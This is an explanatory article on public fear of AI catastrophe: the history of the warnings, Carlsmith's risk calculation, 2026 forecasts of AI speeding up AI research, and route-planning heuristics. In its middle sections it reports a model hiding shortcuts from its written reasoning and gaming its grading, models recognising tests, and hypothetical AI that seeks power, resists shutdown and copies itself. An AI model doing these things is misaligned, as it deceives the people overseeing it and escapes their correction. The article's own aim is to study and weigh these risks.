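# Public Fear of Unchecked AI Progress, and How It Is Weighed Against AI's Usefulness

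## What people fear, and how the fear entered public debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that once seemed to need a human mind, such as holding a conversation, reading an X-ray or writing a program. Many people believe that AI could harm humanity, perhaps beyond repair, if its progress goes unchecked, meaning that no law, test, agreement or deliberate slowdown restrains it. Others see AI chiefly as a useful part of the technology industry, a tool for hard problems in computing, software and operations research. Operations research is the mathematical study of how best to schedule, route, allocate and plan under constraints. Assigning airline crews to thousands of flights without breaking a rest rule is one such problem.

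The two views are compatible because one concerns what AI may become and the other what it does now. Most people who gave the well-known warnings held both. An early example is Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) described automation as a two-edged sword that could serve humanity or destroy it. The real disagreement is about how well AI's usefulness today predicts whether much stronger systems will be safe, and what to do while that remains unknown.

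### The main terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that AI surveillance made impossible to overthrow would count as such a loss, even if most people lived through it. The catastrophe can also be gradual. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions wear a society down until it fails. A superintelligent system is one that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify.

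Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. The idea predates the term. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory would have worked as programmed, but the owner had given it the wrong goal. Wiener advised checking that a machine's goal matches "the purpose which we really desire" before starting it, if it will run too fast to interrupt.

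An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps by itself. For example, an agent could compare flights, book one and put it in the traveller's calendar, rather than only answering a question about flights as a chatbot might.

P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such an estimate is clear only if it specifies the event and the period it covers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quoted two similar estimates long before the term was common. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought humanity had a better than even chance of coming through. As Joy reports them, neither estimate is limited to AI or to a stated period, so they are hard to compare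 with each other or with a modern p(doom).

### Four fears under one name

People who say they are afraid of AI may be thinking of extinction or loss of control, deliberate misuse by other people, immediate harms such as job loss, or nothing specific. Evidence about one of these fears is often poor evidence about another.

People who fear that AI will cause human extinction usually fear that humans will lose control of it first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as one of the main risks of general-purpose AI. In its summary of the report, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says loss of control means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control may be very difficult or impossible. This is more likely if systems are "misaligned", with goals that conflict with what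 developers, users or society want. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some call it implausible.

Joy quoted a passage in which people lose control without any revolt by the machines. They hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until society depends on them so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide". The passage came from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy called Kaczynski's crimes murderous but thought the reasoning needed an answer.

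In deliberate misuse, by contrast, the machine does what its user intends. In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener discussed a Dominican friar's speculation about a machine that would govern a state. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to seize power, but he feared that some person or group would use it to tighten their control over everyone else. Joy worried about much smaller groups, which might need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, to cause mass destruction. Experts now worry about misuse ranging from crime and manipulation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks, according to a summary of the 2026 safety report by the sustainable-development institute IISD. Better alignment does not automatically prevent misuse, since a system can be aligned with a criminal's intentions.

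Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or will cause soon, including job loss, bias, fraud, false information and loss of privacy. Some also count as misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice, but many occur without anyone intending harm. Job loss is the oldest of these worries. Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour. He thought the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established, and expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". Unemployment on that scale did not follow. The effects of general-purpose AI on labour markets were still mixed at the start of 2026, according to the account of the safety report in Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Researchers can count harms of this kind, which makes arguments about them easier to settle.

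General unease is harder to define, because the person who feels it has no particular outcome in mind. Joy traced his unease to an evening in 1998, when Kurzweil predicted in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them. The books and arguments came later. When Joy took the same material to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Both men knew the technology well, so knowledge alone does not explain the difference. Unease may still be a reasonable response to something new and fast, but it makes polls hard to interpret, because a respondent who ticks "concerned" could be thinking of a lost job, a faked video or the end of the world.

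### The public warnings, 1950 to 2023

The English novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863, before computers existed, that machines might come to rule. Scientists began to give this warning around 1950, in Wiener's book and in a talk by the mathematician Alan Turing on BBC radio. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, told listeners to expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, much as Butler had imagined.

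Wiener at first thought this went too far, and in 1954 advised readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously. By 1960 he had changed his mind and thought Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer as machines grew more capable. His main example in an article that year was a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours. Wiener also complained that the public was not worried enough. The man in the street, he wrote, believed that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put in, and so brushed the dangers aside. This was Wiener's impression and not a survey finding, but it is some evidence against the idea that the public has always been afraid of thinking machines.

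At about the same time, the popular press carried the reply that AI is a tool like any other. The magazine article *Machines Smarter Than Men?* presented an interview with Wiener alongside the opinion of the computer scientist Robert Fano, who compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but should not be banned for that reason. The comparison addresses the fear of misuse, but not Wiener's later worry about machines that learn.

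In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly quote the passage as a warning. But Good wrote in his opening sentence, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, though no one did.

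Joy's essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* brought the subject to a large readership in the technology industry. Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was not opposed to technology in general, but argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) shared a new danger because their products could copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research altogether. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. People who want to stop AI have had much the same argument since with people who want to guide its development.

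The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, was much milder. Its signers called the potential benefits huge, thought an end to disease and poverty conceivable, and asked for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". The institute, which works to reduce existential risks, had drafted a text that people with opposite opinions could sign. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had both warned that AI might end the human race, signed it. So did the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided coverage of the risks was damaging the field's reputation, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. Because the letter asked for so little, we can infer almost nothing from the signatures about how many signers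 feared extinction.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The centre kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted them to see how many others shared that concern. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the journalist Kevin Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signers. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

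The statement probably made news because the people building AI were now giving the warning themselves. It is evidence that well-informed people took the risk seriously, but not of how common their opinion was among AI researchers, because people who disagree with a statement do not sign it.

Since then AI has come into everyday use. In February 2026 the think tank BISI, writing about the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million. More than half the population used them in some countries, but less than a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. The 2015 letter used "intelligent agent" for anything that perceives and acts in some environment, a definition broad enough to include a thermostat. Agents are now products that carry out long tasks on their own, and Inside Privacy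 notes the safety report's concern that this autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. This year has also brought incidents involving such agents and new warnings from inside the industry.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Researchers need more than one method to answer three separate questions: whether the fear is justified, how people came to have it, and what they want done about it.

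Arguments and the record of AI in use bear most directly on whether the fear is justified. Readers can learn from an argument what would have to be true for AI to cause a catastrophe, and which premise to dispute. But careful reasoning alone can't establish the premises, and a tidy argument can come with a bad forecast, as Good's missed date shows. The record of use consists of things that happened, such as improved schedules, working programs and accidents, but all of it comes from systems that already exist. Years of safe service by today's tools are weak evidence about a far more capable system, and weaker still if that system could mislead the people testing it.

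A survey with a representative sample and careful wording can estimate how many people fear AI and what they fear about it, but not whether they are right. Surveys of AI researchers are a partial exception because the respondents know the technology. However, being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and the researchers who respond may differ from those who don't.

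Explaining where a belief came from is harder. Researchers can count themes across a large body of news stories, novels or films, a method called content analysis. This shows what audiences could have absorbed, which may be quite different from what they did absorb. To identify causes, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different texts. If the groups' opinions then differ by too much to be chance, the texts must have caused the difference. But these experiments are artificial, because reading one article for a study is not much like living through years of headlines.

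Researchers can't randomly assign people to experience a major AI accident, so they study the effect of real events by comparing polls taken before and after. These comparisons can show that opinion changed, but it is hard to tell how much the event contributed, because other news breaks in the same weeks and a small change in a question's wording can shift the results as much as the event did.

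## The argument that unchecked AI progress could harm humanity

The fear that people will lose control of AI rests on roughly the following argument. AI becomes better than people at the tasks that bring power. Developers have strong reasons to build systems that pursue goals by themselves, but training does not reliably give these systems the goals that developers intended. Whatever its goal, a system is usually more likely to achieve it if it has power and nobody can switch it off. Competition leads developers to release systems before they understand them well. If a system far more capable than people then goes wrong, people may be unable to correct it.

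The argument requires most of its steps to hold at once, but it doesn't require a machine that is conscious or hates anyone. People who reject the conclusion usually doubt one step in particular, and two works help to locate these doubts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the case in six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith worked on existential risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and concedes that most of the people he discussed the report with were already worried. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), reconstructs three common objections and finds all of them inadequate. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, so the paper is not entirely neutral.

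### Systems that outperform people and pursue goals

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They need not be superintelligent, but they must also make and carry out plans, and their model of the world must include how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The main reason to expect such systems eventually is that the brain has physical limits. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most hundreds of times a second. A computer chip runs through billions of cycles a second, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

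Greater intelligence may not bring control, though. Writers on the subject often point out that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

Developers build systems that pursue goals mostly for commercial reasons. A firm that wants its stock reordered and its deliveries rerouted would rather hand over the whole job than approve every step. One objection is that a collection of narrow tools might do the work just as well, without any single system that plans and understands its own position. Mainly for this reason, Carlsmith gave a 20 percent chance that there would not be strong incentives to build such a system. The objection is much weaker now that companies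 sell agents for long tasks, but an agent that plans deliveries need not understand what it would gain from power over people.

### Goals that training fails to instil

Swoboda and colleagues use the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. He made the same mistake as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, and better instructions might have saved them both.

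A second problem remains even when the instructions are right. Developers do not write a modern AI system's goals directly. They train it to score well on some measure of behaviour, and systems with quite different goals can get the same scores. In the same way, a student who loves history and one who has learned to please the examiner may hand in equally good papers and behave differently only when the examiner is gone.

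Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave a small example from Google's own work. In one training run, engineers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so the first figure made the model's conduct look much better than it was. These were shortcuts in assigned tasks, which are far from a bid for power. Still, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had partly taught the model to leave them out of its written reasoning.

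Optimists reply that training need not be perfect, because a system only has to behave well in the situations it will actually face. Carlsmith thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading.

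Such results are less reassuring if a system can recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives as one precondition of the danger that some systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report notes that models had become better at telling test settings from real ones. This weakens the evidence from good behaviour in tests, but it does not show that the behaviour is a pretence.

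### Power as a means to other ends

An AI system can seek power without valuing it. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website running for ten years. The agent will fail if someone switches it off, and extra money and computers would help it succeed. Much the same is true of an agent looking for a cure for cancer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term instrumental convergence for the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

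Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has made the best-known objection. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. They said that humans have this drive because evolution favoured it, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the argument that AI could be dangerous does not depend on such a drive, since even a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off before it does so. LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

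LeCun is right that power-seeking depends on the kind of goal. A system whose task ends in five minutes has little to gain from acquiring a data centre, so the claim that "almost any goal" leads to power-seeking fits long, open-ended tasks much better than short ones. However, developers are now trying to sell systems for those long tasks. Training also has to instil any safeguard, so LeCun's answer works only if training is more reliable than the pessimists believe.

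The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong. Carlsmith's counterexample is a program built to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, but would never lead it to discover that it should try to win. Similarly, a system could understand what people value and still pursue other goals.

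Official assessors accept part of this argument. Bengio and colleagues, whose 2026 safety report is backed by about thirty countries, take loss of control seriously. They concluded in February that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause it but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

### Why "unchecked" matters

Developers may have good reasons to release an AI system before they understand it, even when waiting would be better for everyone. If they always waited, the problems described so far could be real and still do little harm.

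In an example with invented figures, two firms can each release a new system now or test it for six more months. A firm that releases while its rival waits takes $10 billion of business from the rival. Each early release also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $20 billion. Each firm would bear $2 billion of this, and the rest of the world $16 billion.

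If both firms wait, neither gains or loses money. If only one releases, it gains $8 billion and its rival loses $12 billion. If both release, neither takes business from the other, and each loses $4 billion. Each firm therefore does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. It gains $8 billion instead of nothing if the rival waits, and loses $4 billion instead of $12 billion if the rival releases. So both release and lose money, and people who had no say in the decision bear an expected cost of $32 billion.

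Both firms would be better off under a rule that made both wait. An executive can therefore sincerely ask for regulation and keep racing until it takes effect. The rule could also be a liability rule. If each firm had to pay the full $20 billion for its own early release, it would do better to wait, whatever its rival did. But few firms could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and no one would be alive to sue them after an extinction.

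Governments face similar incentives, and no authority above them can impose a rule. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that the mere sense of an AI arms race could discourage safety precautions and make international coordination harder. A race could be dangerous even without superintelligence, they argue, because it could make war between major powers more likely, which could involve nuclear or biological weapons.

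Some critics conclude that the real danger is human recklessness and greed, and that society should address those rather than spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They answer that if "frailty" covers every human mistake, the claim is true but not useful. If it covers only foolish or selfish conduct, a disaster might still come from people who each act sensibly. Neither firm in the example is foolish, and urging prudence would not change what either does.

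The race is the part of the argument that people can most easily change, and there are some encouraging precedents. Carlsmith cites the decline of nuclear power in the United States after several accidents, and the general avoidance of human cloning, as cases where societies held back a technology they could have pursued. But much of the restraint on nuclear power came after the accidents, and people can respond to an accident this way only if they and their institutions survive it.

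### Whether people could step in

Many people find the last step the hardest to believe, because it seems that someone could always switch the AI off. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (He has since called AI an existential risk, mostly because of misuse.) The psychologist Steven Pinker said the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer is not to build one. The researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that AI depends on people for electricity and chips, so an intelligent system would have reason to preserve people until machines ran the whole economy.

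Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in chances to intervene once a superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, copy itself to other computers and hack into other systems. It would also expect people to try to shut it down and could prepare for that. Swoboda and colleagues think intervening earlier is more promising, but this requires people to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined.

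The reply about the later chances is less conclusive than it looks. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning and persuasion too, so the definition largely implies that it would win. Carlsmith warns against treating "better than human" as if it meant "arbitrarily capable". A real system might be excellent at programming but poor at dealing with people, and it would face defenders with their own AI tools. Some ways of gaining power, such as developing new weapons, also require factories and physical experiments, which are slow and hard to hide.

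The first dangerous systems might therefore fail in ways that people could contain. Carlsmith expects such failures and thinks they could serve as warnings, leading to recalls, new laws and international agreements. This could go wrong if AI improved too fast for anyone to learn from the failures, if a system behaved well until misbehaving was worth the risk, or if safer methods cost so much that cautious developers fell behind.

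### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith quantified the argument by estimating how likely each claim is to be true by 2070, assuming all the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build capable, planning, strategically aware systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to release | 40% | 20.8% |
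| Some released systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is about 5 percent. The fifth factor drops to 0.40 because Carlsmith thinks a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the defeat of humanity.

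Because the factors are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result. Raising the probability that safe systems are difficult to build from 40 to 80 percent gives a result of about 10 percent, while lowering it to 10 percent gives 1.3 percent. Setting the first two claims at 100 percent also gives about 10 percent. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the factors and got results from about 1 to about 40 percent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

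Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the claims are not independent, because each probability already takes the earlier claims as true. But it is hard to estimate probabilities this way. Someone estimating the chance that AI takes power from humanity may picture today's world instead of one in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. People may also be reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, in which case each added claim biases the final estimate downward. Catastrophe might also happen without one of the claims being true, so Carlsmith treats the result as a lower bound for this type of disaster. Carlsmith also has doubts that suggest the estimate may be too high, including that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and that most of Carlsmith's colleagues were worried to begin with.

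In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected to the framing of the six claims. They list what must go wrong for catastrophe to occur, but one could equally list what must go right for humanity to be safe. If safety needs five things, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of getting all five is only 33 percent, which leaves a 67 percent chance of failure. A perfectly consistent person would get the same answer from either list, but real people making moderate guesses at each step can easily put the risk near 5 percent using the first list and well above half using the second.

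This kind of calculation can show where two people disagree and whether someone's overall worry fits their opinions about the parts. The result still depends on six guesses, so it is not a measurement. Surveys of AI researchers, whose own estimates also vary widely, do not solve this problem, because averaging many guesses still only summarises opinion.

### The case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, reject the 5 percent figure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die. They do not claim to know when this would happen, and they want an international halt to prevent it.

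Yudkowsky and Soares argue much as Carlsmith does, but they see far less chance that luck will save humanity. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and they do not know what goals result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to seek energy-rich food but produced a species that enjoys artificial sweeteners. They expect a superintelligence to have similarly strange preferences, most of which would be better satisfied in a world without people. They also expect it to win, leaving humanity no second attempt. They can't say how it would win, just as a beginner can predict that a chess champion will win but can't predict the moves.

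The gap between Yudkowsky and Soares and Carlsmith is smaller than it looks, because Yudkowsky and Soares are claiming what would happen if someone built superintelligence. If Carlsmith's first two claims are taken as true, his estimate is about 10 percent. That is still far from certainty, but part of the remaining gap comes from the systems being considered. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind that outclasses humanity completely, while Carlsmith's estimate also covers systems that exceed people only in some areas and that people might defeat.

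Six equal factors multiply to 95 percent only if each is above 99 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this sets up the problem the wrong way, and Soares has criticised Carlsmith on much the same grounds as Lifland did. But reversing the list doesn't justify that much confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to be nearly sure that training will go wrong and that no weaker system will teach people how to fix it in time. The evolution analogy shows that this could happen, but it is poor evidence that it must, because evolution never inspected its results or corrected them on purpose.

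### The charge of speculation

Mitchell called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Critics often add that the idea distracts from present harms, but Swoboda and colleagues found little support for that claim. The argument is partly speculative, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. It relies on reasoning about one, with some evidence from the behaviour of weaker systems.

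The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that critics put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

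Price proposes commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough standard for a danger to the whole species. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent is half a million times as high. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is for a single flight and the second is for about fifty years, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

One objection is that this principle would let anyone stop anything by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that any practical judgement has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. The principle therefore depends on at least some trust in estimates like Carlsmith's. It is a good reason to investigate the risk, but not to dismiss everyone who rates it low. It also leaves open which precautions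 are worth taking. A pause that delayed new medicines would harm people too, and those who hold the normal technology view, that AI will spread and remain governable like earlier inventions, give much more weight to such losses.

### How fast AI is progressing

The speed of progress affects how long people have to notice and correct mistakes. Speed matters most if AI starts to accelerate AI research, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, and companies began trying to measure it in 2026.

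The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence within a year. In February 2026, group members Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the full automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

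Forecasts jumped on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI systems, even if it could hire the world's best people to replace the AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

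Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

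This evidence is serious, but it has major gaps. Anthropic removed most of the material METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that material could be interpreted in more than one way. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling. Most of their methods gave a date between early 2027 and mid-2028, but the methods are less independent than their number suggests, because several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own reports about its staff and tasks.

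By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. AI had automated some parts of the research, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI was already writing most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI could write most of the code without significantly speeding up research if other steps, such as waiting for experiments, took most of the time.

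Weeks later the laboratory's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say nearly the opposite. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a Chinese report whose title asks why Gemini is suddenly good again, gives recursive self-improvement as Kavukcuoglu's answer. Both statements may be honest. The October report measured the overall pace of research up to one model, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining gains that included later ones, and people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps with programming to AI that needs no human help. Google also had an interest in each message. A safety report is better received if it finds no runaway progress, and in August the research firm SemiAnalysis had declared that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory, which gave Kavukcuoglu a reason to advertise its progress.

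Other measurements from November fall between these positions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but still perform unevenly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available models for METR and found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

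On this evidence, Carlsmith's 65 percent probability of capable systems by 2070 now looks too low. Even the sceptical findings concern only how much AI is speeding up research this year. The evidence on pace has much less bearing on whether such systems would have the wrong goals. Faster research could help people trying to solve that problem as well as people making it more urgent. But if the November forecasts are roughly right, those trying to solve it will have a year or two, whereas Carlsmith's calculation allowed for almost fifty.

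## What AI does in computing and operations research, and what that record shows

People who think the fear of AI is exaggerated can point out that companies have used AI and closely related methods for decades to plan routes, schedule machines and check circuit designs. The companies could usually measure the benefit and correct the mistakes. Anyone who expects much worse from future systems has to explain why this experience is a poor guide. Operations research is a good place to begin because it is unusually clear there what the computer is doing and how well.

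### Why planning a delivery route is hard

Suppose a van's round trip has 20 stops, including the depot where it starts and finishes. The driver can visit any of 19 customers first, then any of the remaining 18, and so on, which gives 19! (19 × 18 × 17 × … × 1) possible orders. Every trip appears twice in that count, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 different round trips, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion trips a second would take almost two years to check them all. With 30 stops, it would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

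Mathematicians call this the travelling salesman problem. Tens of thousands of other problems are related to it, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Fortnow believes no such method exists, but adds that existing software could still work well on the problems people care about.

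The theory concerns the worst case, and real delivery routes are rarely that hard to plan. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists.

### How a computer finds a good route anyway

Route-planning software usually relies on heuristics, methods that find good solutions quickly but don't guarantee the best one. For example, suppose a depot and three customers are on one straight road. Customer A is 2 km east of the depot, B is 3 km west, and C is 8 km east.

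A simple heuristic is to drive to the nearest customer not yet visited. The van goes to A (2 km), then to B (5 km, because C is 6 km from A), then to C (11 km) and back to the depot (8 km), a total of 26 km. The route is poor because the van passes the depot on its way from B to C.

The software then looks for small changes that shorten the trip. One common change is to remove two legs and reconnect the pieces differently. If the software removes A–B and C–depot, which total 13 km, it can put in A–C and B–depot, which total 9 km. The new route is 22 km long. On a real map the software may try millions of such changes and keep the ones that help. It can get stuck at a route that no single change improves, so it sometimes removes part of the route and rebuilds it.

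To judge whether 22 km is good, the software computes a lower bound, a distance that no route can beat. Every stop needs one leg in and one leg out, so the software adds up the two shortest legs at each stop and halves the total, because this counts each leg twice. The sums are 5 km for the depot, 7 for A, 8 for B and 14 for C, so the lower bound is half of 34 km, or 17 km. The 22 km route is therefore at most about 29 percent longer than the best one.

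That guarantee is weak, but a better bound is available here. The van has to reach both B and C, which are 11 km apart, and return to where it started, so no route can be shorter than 22 km. The route found is exactly that long, so it is a best route, and the software can stop without trying the rest. On real maps, more elaborate mathematics gives bounds that are often within a percent or so of the length of the route found.

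A model trained on past deliveries can estimate how long a leg will take at five in the afternoon, or guess which legs probably belong in a good route so that the software tries them first. A bad guess about the legs only wastes computing time, since the bound does not depend on it, but a bad estimate of travel times is worse because the software will optimize the route for the wrong traffic conditions.

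Much of this kind of software was once called AI. In 1968 researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a search method they had devised to help a wheeled robot navigate. Video games and navigation software now use A* and its descendants, and hardly anyone calls them AI. The same is largely true of programs that filter spam or read handwritten postcodes. This pattern is some reason to expect that today's AI will come to seem ordinary too. But most of the systems that lost the name did one well-understood job, so the pattern is weaker evidence about systems that can do many.

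### AlphaEvolve and the search for better programs

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It searches for better heuristics by using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write them as computer programs.

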